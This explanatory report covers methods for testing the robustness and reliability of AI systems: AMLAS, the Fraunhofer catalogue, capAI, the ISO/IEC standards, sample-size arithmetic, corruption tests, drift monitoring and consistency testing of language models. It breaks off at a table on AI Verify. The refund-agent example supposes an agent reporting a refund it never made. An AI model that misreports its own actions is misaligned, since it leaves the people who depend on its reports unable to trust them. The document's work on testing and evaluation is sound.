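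As with systems A and B in the first section, the 95% figure does not show how the failures are distributed. If all the missed frames belong to one sign in twenty, the car will never detect that sign, and a test on separate pictures cannot reveal this.

The second stage, *requirements*, turns these demands into measures that suit a model. Hawkins and colleagues insist that the requirements always cover both performance and robustness. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the real signs a model finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes fit the signs.

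A single number does not guarantee that a detector meets all three safety requirements, though it is a convenient way to cover them. A detector that finds 92% of signs and never raises a false alarm can score 0.92 while missing too many signs. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers can rarely rely on a single measure. As a safeguard, AMLAS requires experts to check, by review or simulation, that the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones. Paterson and colleagues say that the detector's developers would have to show this for the 0.90 limit.

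### From data to the verification log

The third stage, *data management*, concerns four properties: relevance to the place of use, completeness, accuracy of the labels, and balance between the classes. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. The six robustness features have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, and the team is supposed to cover every viable one. If all were viable, ten pictures of each would come to more than 17,000. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to achieve in an open world. Their imaginary team has too few pictures of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. It then needs another side-claim, that synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does.

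The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train the model on the first and compare candidate models on the second, but they never see the third, which is for verification. In the fourth stage, *model learning*, they choose among the candidates that meet the requirements and record their decisions in a development log. They have to explain their choice in the log because one candidate may miss fewer signs while another may raise fewer false alarms.

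*Verification*, the fifth stage, comes closest to the five-part test specification. The team must carry out at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, with sufficient independence from the developers. The verification log records each test, the reason for it, its bounds and parameters where appropriate, and the steps taken to keep the verification data from the developers. An outsider could tell from such a log if a team had tested only in light fog.

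Fog is the hardest condition for the stop-sign detector. In an illustrative graph, the score drops below 0.90 when the fog exceeds a level of 0.5. The team can argue that the detector is robust enough if normal fog stays below that level, but it first has to establish how much fog on a real road corresponds to 0.5. Hawkins and colleagues similarly point out that a mathematical proof that a picture can tolerate a pixel change of 0.06 is of little use in judging robustness to rain.

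The verification data should over-represent difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. This is a good way to find failures, but the score on these data therefore doesn't estimate how often the car will miss signs on an ordinary drive.

In the last stage, *deployment*, the team checks that the model still works in the car. The car's small computer may store the model's weights less precisely, for example, so the team repeats the verification tests on that hardware. The 2025 version expands this stage from three activities to four. Developers now write down their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, and check the platform against them before testing the integrated component. Paterson and colleagues also emphasise monitoring the model in use, to check its performance and whether the original safety requirements still make sense.

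### Where researchers have applied AMLAS

The published applications are mostly accounts of building a safety case. One team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first two stages were the hardest, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. The team then wrote specific requirements to address the hazard, including some that constrained how the model learned.

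Another team, led by Markus Borg, built an assurance case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The team also found that context and safety requirements mattered greatly, especially in combination with simulation. A third project applied the whole method to a wildfire alert system and organised the argument around two hazards, missed fires and false alarms.

While deploying a program that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, the team discovered a hazard that nobody had listed at the design stage. The program could classify a sample correctly as cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map. This would have counted as a success in an accuracy test. The team went back to the first stage and revised its hazard analysis.

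Paterson and colleagues do not report that AMLAS made any of these systems safer or more robust. They value Borg's study as independent evidence and are running more case studies. Their open questions include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements. AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, and the 2025 article largely leaves out large language models. A company with a chatbot can borrow the structure but will have to work out most of the requirements itself.

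### The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue

AMLAS starts from physical hazards, which suits a car better than a program that sorts job applications. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) offers a catalogue for AI applications of all kinds. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS first published it in German in July 2021. Developers can use the catalogue to document their work, and outside assessors to examine an application.

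The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the assessor first rates the need for protection as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could cause. If the need is low, the assessor can skip the dimension. For instance, a program that checks car bodies for dents may not need a fairness assessment.

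Reliability is the only dimension whose rating can never be low, because if an application's mistakes caused no damage, not even financial loss, its owner could replace it with a program that produces random answers. The assessor must examine every risk area of a dimension rated medium or high. Robustness is a risk area of reliability, so every application that goes through the full procedure must have its robustness analysed. This is a clear advance on ALTAI, which a team can complete without considering changed inputs.

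After the rating, the assessor identifies the risks in each area and sets objectives for how much risk is acceptable. Criteria then make the objectives checkable. Poretschkin and colleagues do not set universal thresholds, because a limit that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. A program that suggests the next word in handwritten notes can be allowed more mistakes than one that verifies signatures on contracts. Anyone who uses a numerical metric must therefore define a target interval for the application and justify it.

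The next step covers the measures, which the catalogue groups by where they apply: the data, the AI component, its embedding in the wider system, and its operation. Depending on the type of measure, the developer supplies a document, a test report or a process description. A test report must describe the set-up and the test data as well as the result. Finally, the assessor judges whether the measures meet the criteria in each risk area, summarises each dimension, and weighs the dimensions against one another.

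### Reliability in five risk areas

The reliability dimension has five risk areas. The table shows how each might apply to the triage program.

| Risk area | Example of a question about the triage program |
|---|---|
| Reliability in standard cases | How often does it choose the right category for typical patients with complete records? |
| Robustness | Does it still do so when a reading is missing or slightly wrong? |
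| Intercepting errors at model level | Does it reject an impossible blood pressure instead of using it? |
| Uncertainty estimation | When it reports 60% confidence, is it right about 60% of the time? |
| Control of dynamics | Does anyone notice when a flu epidemic changes the mix of patients? |

The division is useful because these failures need different tests and remedies. A program can be accurate for typical patients, fail when the cuff slips off, and report the same confidence in both cases. The assessor therefore has to set criteria for each area and judge it separately.

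In the robustness area, the hospital might name the risk that a missing reading delays treatment. Its first criterion would have the code RE-R-RO-CR-01 and could require that 99% to 100% of category 1 patients stay in that category when their blood-pressure reading is missing. To cover all four groups of measures, the hospital could then add incomplete records to the training data, test the model on 1,000 altered records, show the nurse a warning, and count missing readings every month. The codes help a reviewer trace a test result back to the criterion it is meant to satisfy.

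An application can miss a criterion and still pass. The assessor records the discrepancy and considers it later, and may accept it if it is within reasonable limits and unavoidable because of a trade-off with another dimension. Some flexibility is sensible because, for example, greater transparency can help attackers. But a developer could also use it to explain away an inconvenient result, so the list of discrepancies is worth reading before the final verdict. An application can also receive a positive assessment before anyone uses it, based on planned monitoring, and only a later assessment can establish whether the monitoring works.

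In *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI*, Fraunhofer reports successful tests of the catalogue in numerous pilot projects. This suggests that companies can follow the procedure, but it is not evidence that the assessments found weaknesses or made systems more robust. Newer schemes give companies an incentive to go through this kind of assessment. The *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026) from Know Center, an Austrian research centre, sets the conditions for a quality seal and adds digital sovereignty to the usual principles. However, customers may look at the seal and never read the test results behind it.

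### capAI: five stages and a public scorecard

The third method relies more on good process. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) present *capAI*, a procedure for organisations that have to check their own high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act, then still a draft. They argue that developers can avoid the most common failures by adopting a standardised process that others can audit. The German Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* describes a similar assumption behind process testing in general, that good processes lead to good applications.

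The procedure follows a system through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. It produces three documents:

- The *internal review protocol* has a checklist for each stage and covers the organisation's awareness of possible failures, its performance, and its resources for preventing and correcting them. Access is restricted, although the organisation may have to disclose the protocol in a legal dispute.
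- The *summary datasheet* describes the system's purpose, functionality and performance for a public EU database.
- The *external scorecard* is optional and informs customers and others about the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

In *capAI*, Floridi and colleagues picture trustworthiness as a cone of sand, with legal compliance at the bottom, technical robustness above it and ethics at the top. They describe a technically robust system as one that performs to expectations "under all conceivable scenarios". Nobody can test every conceivable scenario, so an engineer would have to list specific ones, such as missing readings, typing errors and an epidemic, and set a limit for each.

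They say that the procedure centres on ethical aspects, the top of the cone, which an organisation can assess once its system is lawful and robust. Robustness is thus largely a precondition that the organisation must establish by other means. It also has no heading of its own on the scorecard, so a hospital that buys a triage program may have to ask for the robustness results separately.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Assessment* describes capAI as undergoing validation with firms, but gives no results. The official record shows its last revision in July 2022, two years before the EU adopted the final Act, so anyone who uses it for compliance needs to check it against the current law. Researchers still refer to it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) names it as one of the few studies that deal with particular assessment procedures in detail.

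### The three methods and the five-part specification

| Part of the specification | AMLAS | Fraunhofer catalogue | capAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model, then the component in its real system | The application, with a description of the system around it | The AI system throughout its life cycle |
| Expected behaviour | Follows from the hazards of the whole system | Follows from a risk analysis | Performance "to expectations" |
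| Disturbance applied | Domain experts set ranges for each relevant condition | The assessor identifies the relevant risks to robustness | "All conceivable scenarios" |
| Procedure | At least one independent, logged activity per requirement | Measures with documents, test reports or process descriptions | A review of the organisation's practice at each stage |
| Acceptance criterion | The developer sets limits and justifies them | The developer sets and justifies a target interval, but a miss need not mean failure | The organisation has to define its expectations |

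AMLAS is the most complete of the three, since a team that follows it will have dealt with every part by the fifth stage. The Fraunhofer catalogue is nearly as complete and applies to more kinds of system. Neither supplies numbers for the acceptance criteria, which is reasonable because both have to work for cars as well as hospitals. *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues, 2020) had urged developers to define testable acceptance criteria wherever possible, and asked how the field could agree on a common set. These methods require developers to set their own criteria but do not answer that question.

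### Sound arguments built on weak tests

An assurance case can be logical and still rest on poor evidence. If the triage hospital had required the program to keep only 90% of the sickest patients in category 1, its argument would have had the same form. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines this problem in a case about misusing an advanced AI system for cyberattacks. It notes that Bloomfield and Rushby's framework does not set a threshold for how strong the evidence must be, so practitioners must propose their own.

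The same paper considers a case where evidence indicates that a safeguard can detect misuse, but doubt remains about whether it does so in time. Practitioners are supposed to set such doubts aside when weighing the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby return to them in a separate step, where they want to eliminate all but negligible risks. But a detector that sounds the alarm after the attack is of little use, so someone who looks only at the calculated weight could easily become too confident.

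Defenders of assurance cases reply, largely correctly, that the format makes weak tests visible. A team that answers yes to an ALTAI question about testing does not have to reveal its limit, whereas the 90% limit would appear in the hospital's case, where any reviewer could challenge it. Written side-claims help in the same way. The nurse could object to the deleted readings because the case recorded where they came from.

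The reply assumes a reviewer who knows the field, has access to the case and is free to object. Authors tend to look for evidence that supports their own claims, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defeaters partly to counter this bias. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents an automated way to analyse the meaning of a case, which can reveal contradictions between claims. However, the triage case contains no contradictions, and recognising when cuffs fail takes experience of working with patients.

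A reviewer also needs some power to act on an objection. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) gives an example of a ten-level development process in which each level ends with a review and tests. A project may move from proof of principle to systems development only when data support its earlier research claims, and military customers sit on the review panel at an earlier level. A hospital has similar leverage over the supplier of a triage program if it asks to see the assurance case before signing the contract.

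## How to design a robustness and reliability test

Reviewers who know what a strong test looks like can more easily challenge a weak one. The standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series on the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI systems. They have published two parts and are working on a third. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview of methods.

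### Six steps and three kinds of method

ISO/IEC divides an assessment into six steps: stating the robustness goals and metrics, planning the tests, carrying them out, analysing the outcome, interpreting it, and deciding whether the system has met the goals. The planning step ends with a written protocol that covers the reasons for the tests, their design and methods, and how the assessors will keep records. For this protocol, ISO/IEC refers to the plans used in clinical investigations. A good protocol would contain all five parts of the test specification from the first section.

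If the system misses its goals, the assessors return to an earlier step, where they may add goals, change metrics or plan new tests. This makes sense when the test was faulty, but it also allows a team to keep trying until something passes. Suppose a team tests 14 inadequate versions of a model, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. A protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the report should list the failed ones.

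The tests can use three kinds of method. With *statistical methods*, assessors run the system on a dataset and calculate, for instance, how often it fails. With *formal methods*, they try to prove mathematically that it stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. *Empirical methods* rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, as in a field trial. Other assessors can reproduce a statistical result from the same data, but may not be able to reproduce an empirical result that depends on someone's opinion. None of these methods measures robustness as a whole, so ISO/IEC expects assessors to combine them.

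### Proving that an output is stable

The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods. It defines *stability* as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. The definition is in words, but a common way to write stability around a single input is:

|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

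Here *x* is a particular input, such as a patient's record, *x*′ is an altered version of it, and *f* gives the model's output. The output may change by no more than δ (delta) for any *x*′ within distance ε (epsilon) of *x*. If the model chooses a category, the category must stay the same.

A toy version of the triage program shows how such a proof works. It calculates an urgency score from three readings, *a*, *b* and *c*, on a common scale:

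score = 2*a* − *b* + 0.5*c*

Patients with a score above 1 go into category 1. One patient scores 1.7, and each of the three readings behind that score may be wrong by up to ε. In the worst case, all three errors lower the score, by a total of 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. The patient therefore stays in category 1 as long as ε is below 0.2. This calculation covers infinitely many altered records, unlike a random test, which covers only the ones tried.

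Real networks combine millions or billions of such weights with nonlinear functions, so the proof is much harder. Some tools calculate the exact answer but become too slow for large networks. Others run faster by overestimating how far the output can move, but they may not reach a conclusion. A tool that does reach one gives either a proof or a counterexample. ISO/IEC describes transformers, the design behind most language models, as especially difficult to verify.

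The proof for this patient also doesn't apply to the next one. A *global* property would hold for every possible input, but proving it requires defining which inputs are possible. This is feasible for an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, whose inputs, such as distance and speed, have known ranges. It is much harder for a camera, because nobody can easily describe which combinations of pixels make a valid picture of a road. A team could instead choose patients at random, attempt the local proof for each, and report the share for which it succeeded.

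### Sensitivity, relevance and reachability

A program that puts every patient in category 3 is perfectly stable but useless, so stability is only one of the four properties that ISO/IEC describes.

| Property | What assessors check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same when the inputs change | The triage category is the same for a temperature of 37.0 °C and 37.1 °C |
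| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the inputs change | The category becomes more urgent when blood pressure collapses |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most | The oxygen level matters more than the patient's postcode |
| Reachability | Which situations a system can get into over many steps | An aircraft never reaches a collision from any permitted starting position |

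According to a note in the published standard, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to respond to informative changes. This contradicts the standard's own definition and is probably an editing error, since a 2022 ISO/IEC draft stated the relationship correctly.

Relevance tests can reveal a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, such as one that recognises cars by the road beneath them. But experts may disagree about which reasons are acceptable, and ISO/IEC suggests settling such disputes by a vote if necessary. Checking reachability requires a model of the environment as well as of the AI system. If that model leaves out crosswinds, for example, a proof that an aircraft never collides may not hold in wind.

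### Functional trustworthiness and its three elements

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that statistical tests should be the core of every assessment. They compare a trained model to a knife whose makers tried it out on some apples, green broccoli and ripe watermelons. In use, it squashes crooked cucumbers and often fails outside the kitchen. The useful question, they suggest, is how likely the knife is to fail while someone prepares a meal in a private European household. To answer such a question for an AI system, its developers need three things:

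1. **A defined application distribution.** The developers describe the intended use precisely enough for someone else to draw random samples from it. For an X-ray program, this includes the type of machine and how staff position the patient.
2. **Minimum performance requirements.** The developers derive metrics and limits from an analysis of the risks. They decide how often each harmful error may occur, and those limits become the targets for the model.
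3. **A test on independent random samples.** No information about the samples may have reached the training process, either through the data or through the engineers' own knowledge.

For the triage program, the distribution could be all adults who arrive at this emergency department over three months, with their records exactly as the nurses enter them. The requirement could be that the program underrates the urgency of fewer than 1% of category 1 patients. The team would then draw patients at random after it finished training the model.

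Nessler and colleagues reject certifying products with a fixed test set. Such sets are useful for comparing research methods, but once a certificate is worth money, information about the questions will eventually leak into training. They also reject rules that require representative training data. Developers can't control how strongly each example affects a model, so only a test of the finished model can show whether it is accurate or fair.

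Their paper also attacks the 2023 draft of the EU AI Act. They say the draft demands a huge volume of documents without setting any testable level of quality. In their view, calling a test set "sufficiently representative" means nothing unless it was drawn at random from a well-defined distribution after training. They call an assessment that creates a false impression of trust "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent". These criticisms don't automatically apply to the final law.

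The case for random testing is strong, but Nessler and colleagues overstate it when they write that the difference between a trustworthy system and a careless one lies "exclusively" in a precise domain and a statistical test. Elsewhere they accept that human oversight and protection against attacks also matter, though they rank them second. One of them works for TÜV Austria, which tests and certifies products and might gain from mandatory testing, though this doesn't affect the mathematics.

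The more important limitation here is that the three elements mainly establish reliability. Random samples include few examples of rare conditions. If it is foggy on 1% of journeys, 300 random pictures of road signs will include about three with fog. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to sample critical conditions more often if they correct the results mathematically. They also acknowledge that random samples can't measure resistance to deliberate attacks, and that certifying a system for conditions unlike those in its data is an unsolved problem.

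### How many tests are enough

The number of samples determines how small an error rate a test can exclude. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tests. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is 5% or less, a test without failures excludes an error rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To exclude an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a team needs 299 tests without a failure. To exclude 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at that confidence level.

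| Tests without a failure | Error rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | Above about 6% |
| 150 | Above about 2% |
| 299 | 1% and above |
| 2,995 | 0.1% and above |

Small test sets support only modest claims. The developers of the lung-scoring system in Brescia had 150 images with a consensus score, so even a perfect result would have ruled out only error rates above about 2%. If 50 of those images had come from each of three manufacturers, a perfect result for each manufacturer would have ruled out only error rates above about 6%.

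Good systems can also fail this test. A program with a true error rate of 0.5% satisfies the 1% requirement, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. The team can allow one failure if it decides so in advance, but then it needs 473 tests. It can't run 299, see one failure and then add the other 174, because that would give the program a second chance to pass.

For some uses, no practical number of tests is enough. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) says that safety-critical systems must achieve a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this. By the same arithmetic, a team would need about 300 million hours of operation without a failure to demonstrate that rate, or some 34,000 years for a single machine. Engineers therefore need other evidence as well, such as a proof that a simple conventional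 controller will stop the machine if the AI component fails.

### Why the arithmetic fails when conditions change

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that the samples come from the same distribution as the cases the system will handle in use. The tests are not independent if a team takes 3,000 frames from videos of 30 road signs, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Those frames may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests.

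The second assumption fails under distribution shift. Suppose the road-sign classifier makes no mistakes on 2,995 random daytime pictures, which excludes a daytime error rate of 0.1%. The manufacturer then allows the car to drive at night. If one picture in ten is now a night picture, and the classifier gets 20% of those wrong, its overall error rate is about 2%, twenty times the rate that the test seemed to exclude. The calculation was correct for daylight, but testing more daytime pictures wouldn't have revealed the problem.

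The third part of the ISO/IEC series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods and distinguishes difficult conditions inside a system's intended domain from conditions outside it. It is a draft, and voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's schedule. Its example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter and poor microphones are difficult conditions inside the system's domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing the system on Austrian speakers doesn't make it suitable for them, but it helps a buyer know what to expect if some of them call. Even a change in the proportion of men and women among the speakers can alter overall accuracy, so ISO/IEC counts this as a robustness concern too.

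### A corruption test for the road-sign classifier

In the first section, the road-sign classifier passed a test with one kind of noise at one strength. A fuller *corruption test* uses several kinds of disturbance and increases each step by step. In this invented example, the team makes altered copies of 5,000 new pictures and counts how many signs the model classifies correctly. On the unaltered pictures, it classifies 97% correctly.

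| Disturbance | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe: correct or "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (standard deviation of 5%, 10% or 20% of the brightness range) | 95.8% | 91.4% | 78.2% | 97.0% |
| Blur (radius of 1, 2 or 4 pixels) | 96.1% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 96.2% |
| Darkness (brightness reduced by 25%, 50% or 75%) | 96.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 98.1% |
| Artificial fog (contrast reduced by 25%, 50% or 75%) | 94.9% | 88.6% | 63.0% | 95.9% |

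The team set two acceptance criteria before the test. At the mild and moderate levels, which the car will meet regularly, the model must name at least 90% of signs correctly under each disturbance. At the severe level, it must either name the sign correctly or signal uncertainty in at least 95% of the pictures, so that the driver can take over. The team requires 95% statistical confidence for both. The second criterion reflects the ISO/IEC draft, under which a system can also achieve robustness by detecting a disturbance and handing control to a person.

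The model meets the second criterion but fails the first because of moderate fog, so it fails the test. Its average over the eight mild and moderate results is 94%, which would have hidden the problem.

The confidence requirement matters most for results close to the limit. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* pictures, the margin of error for a lower limit at 95% confidence is roughly:

1.645 × √[*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*]

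The score of 91.4% under moderate noise has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the team can be confident that the true accuracy is above 90%. With only 200 pictures, the margin would be 3.3 points, and the same score wouldn't be enough to show this.

ISO/IEC describes two other ways to judge such results. One is to limit how far performance may drop from normal conditions. Accuracy drops 8.4 points in moderate fog, so the model would have passed if the team had set a limit of 10 points instead of a minimum accuracy. The other is to count how often the model's answers differ between each picture and its altered copy. This doesn't require labeled pictures, but it misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer for both.

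The draft requires organisations to set and justify their thresholds before the assessment, but does not specify any values. If a team has no threshold at the start of a project, it may set one during development, after measuring the model's performance. This is practical, but it could tempt a team that has measured 88.6% to set its threshold at 88%.

Organisations must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances. The four disturbances in this example form six pairs, and testing each disturbance at three levels adds 54 tests. Some are more useful than others. Fog at night, for instance, is common and dangerous, so organisations should test it before blur combined with random noise. Software such as the tools in AI Verify can automate parts of this work, but people still have to choose the disturbances.

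### Monitoring drift and retesting after updates

After the failed test, the team could train the model on foggy pictures. The team would then have to repeat the whole test, because the new version may be better in fog but worse in the dark. Nessler and colleagues stress that any change to a model can improve some results and harm others, and that only a new valid test will show which. They consider this a particular problem for systems with frequent automatic updates, because nobody can test every version as thoroughly as the first.

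In *AI Maintenance*, Chen and Das (2023) compare the task to servicing a car. An inspector diagnoses the model, repairs it, and runs the same robustness checklist again. They note that a model can break again after a repair, so one inspection isn't enough. A team can repeat the checklist and still heed the warning by Nessler and colleagues against fixed test sets. It can keep the disturbances, severity levels and limits the same, so that the results remain comparable, but test on new pictures each time. The old pictures are still useful for checking whether a known fault has returned.

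A model may also need retesting when its weights haven't changed. ISO/IEC advises organisations to check the effect of moving a model to hardware that calculates less precisely. While the system is in use, they must regularly collect representative data and use it to test the system against the original thresholds, more often if the risk is high. If the model continues to learn, they must test each new version on both the old and the new data. Otherwise, a model that adapts to a flu epidemic might no longer perform well in an ordinary winter.

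The triage program and the senior nurse normally agree on 91% of the 200 patients in the monthly comparison. The hospital could set an alarm for any month in which they agree on fewer than 174 patients, or 87%. If nothing has changed, chance alone will trigger this alarm in about 2% of months. If the underlying agreement rate falls to 85%, the alarm has about a 75% chance of going off in the first month and a 94% chance of going off within two. A higher limit would detect a decline sooner but cause more false alarms. The senior nurse should rate the patients without seeing the program's proposal, or agreement may stay high while both get worse.

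The hospital can also monitor the inputs, which doesn't require a nurse's judgement. If the share of records without a blood-pressure reading rises from 2% to 9%, the patients or the equipment has probably changed. That is a good reason to check whether the program is making more mistakes.

### Repeated runs and reworded inputs

A test of a language model has to repeat each task and vary its wording. Repetition is needed because language models usually generate words partly at random, so one correct answer doesn't guarantee another, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture. The wording has to vary because a language model's answers may also change with differences in phrasing that a person would ignore.

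*Humanity's First Exam*, the Google study of elementary tasks described in the first section, does both. The researchers put each prompt to each model six times. The four prompts in a family test the same skill with different names, layouts or other details. If a model answers a prompt correctly in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that *k* runs picked at random from them are all correct is:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

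C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If a model answers correctly in five of six runs, its ordinary accuracy is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain only correct answers, so its consistency score for four runs is 33%. Multiplying the scores of the four prompts in a family gives the chance of all 16 answers being correct.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers to a prompt had to be correct. Lower-ranked models dropped much more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. The gap between these two models was 6.6 points in single-try accuracy and 29.4 points in consistency.

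A strict measure always gives a lower score, and the size of the drop depends on how a model's mistakes are distributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread evenly and at random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts it sometimes got right. A developer can reduce occasional mistakes by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help with a prompt that the model always gets wrong.

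The varied prompts were just as informative. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four prompts, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and rarely on the others. Testers who tried only one version of the task could easily have concluded that the models had mastered it.

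These figures don't predict how often a model will fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts on which at least one of a group of earlier models had failed. The test therefore has no application distribution in the sense of Nessler and colleagues. Four people also tried the first prompt of each family, and about 91% of their answers were correct, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. The researchers didn't ask them the same question six times, so the figures don't show that people are more consistent than models.

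The results also depended on details that a careless report might omit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% for consistency at its highest reasoning effort but 35% at a low effort. The researchers counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 4 points. The description of the object tested should therefore include the model's settings, and the procedure should specify how to count refusals.

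*Humanity's First Exam* covers single answers, but agents take many steps and can change the world around them. Suppose an online shop wants to test an agent that handles refunds. The shop could draw 100 past requests at random, write each in three ways and run each version five times, resetting the customer database after every run. It should check the database before each reset, because an agent may report a refund that it never made. In some runs, the payment service should fail to respond.

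That makes 1,500 runs, but they aren't 1,500 independent tests, because each request is run 15 times. If all the runs succeed, the shop can rule out that the agent has trouble with more than about 3% of requests. Using 1,500 in the formula would wrongly lower that figure to 0.2%. The shop could learn more about these 100 requests by repeating them more often, but it would have to test new requests to learn about others.

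Determining which sequences of actions the agent could take is a reachability problem. ISO/IEC recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the range of possible outputs is small enough to cover with a sufficient number of sequences. An agent that writes free text and uses a dozen tools has far too many possible outputs for that. The shop could reduce the problem by requiring a person to approve any refund above €50, then testing whether the agent can issue a larger one without approval.

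### Judging open-ended answers

Every test so far depends on someone recognising a failure. This is easy for a road sign or a database entry, but much harder for a text. Suppose the triage program also writes a short summary of the nurse's notes for the doctor. Two good summaries may share hardly any sentences, and adding the word "not" to one of them could reverse its meaning while leaving the text almost unchanged. The stability formula requires a measure of the distance between outputs, but there is no reliable way to measure how far apart two texts are in meaning.

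Human judges can recognise a good summary, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. One doctor may consider leaving out an allergy a serious failure, while another may expect to find it elsewhere in the record. If the judges disagree on one summary in ten, a reported failure rate of 1% means little. The result may also change when different doctors repeat the test on the same program.

AI judges are faster and can apply the same instructions thousands of times, but they make mistakes too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, one model compared each answer with a reference answer or a list of criteria. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct. That is a good result for short answers with a known solution, but the review didn't measure how many wrong answers the first model accepted, because it covered only those marked wrong.

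Agreement was weaker on questions of interpretation. When two AI judges classified the causes of the failures, they chose the same cause in 84% of cases. One considered 40% of the wrong answers near misses, and the other 32%. One found signs of doubt in 19% of the wrong answers, and the other in 13%. Judges would probably disagree at least as much on questions such as whether a summary is clear or tactful.

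A judge's mistakes also change the sample-size calculation. If a judge notices only half of the dangerous summaries, 299 tests with no reported failures can rule out a true failure rate of 2%, but not 1%. But if the judge wrongly rejects 3% of good summaries, even a perfect program will appear to exceed a 1% limit on failures. A team therefore has to measure its judges' errors before it chooses a limit.

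The hospital can make the task easier by dividing it into questions with clear answers. Does the summary include every allergy in the notes? Are the doses correct? Does it mention a symptom that the nurse didn't record? Two doctors could answer these questions independently, and a third could decide when they disagree. Clarity and tone would still need a general rating, which the hospital should report separately, along with how often the doctors agreed.

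Chatbots are also hard to test because their users choose the inputs. Nessler and colleagues think developers can test typical first questions statistically, and that such tests could be a basis for certification. But a user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question until the chatbot gives a different one. A random sample of ordinary questions can't predict what repeated rephrasing will produce, so developers also need people who try to make the chatbot fail.

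## Frameworks that combine process checks with software tests

Software can do much of the work described in the previous section, such as making foggy copies of road-sign pictures and counting the model's mistakes. Singapore's AI Verify combines this kind of software with a checklist. An organisation answers questions about its practice, runs tests on its model, and gets one report covering both. This seems to improve on ALTAI, which has only questions, although AI Verify sets no level that a test result has to reach.

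### Outcomes, processes and evidence

In *Developing MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework 1.0* (2021), Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission proposed checking some criteria with statistical and technical tests and others with documents. The commission and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the first version of the framework in May 2022. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now develops the tools. An update in May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI.

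The current edition of AI Verify has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth and well-being. Under each principle, it lists desired outcomes, the steps that lead to them, and the evidence an organisation should have. One outcome under robustness is a way to recognise when a change to the system calls for a new review. The step towards it is a review process that highlights changes in code, inputs and outputs, and the evidence is a document such as a procedure manual. The organisation answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. ALTAI has a very similar question but doesn't list a manual as evidence.

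Only four of the 11 principles have what the framework calls technical testing.

| Principle | Test for traditional AI | Test for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
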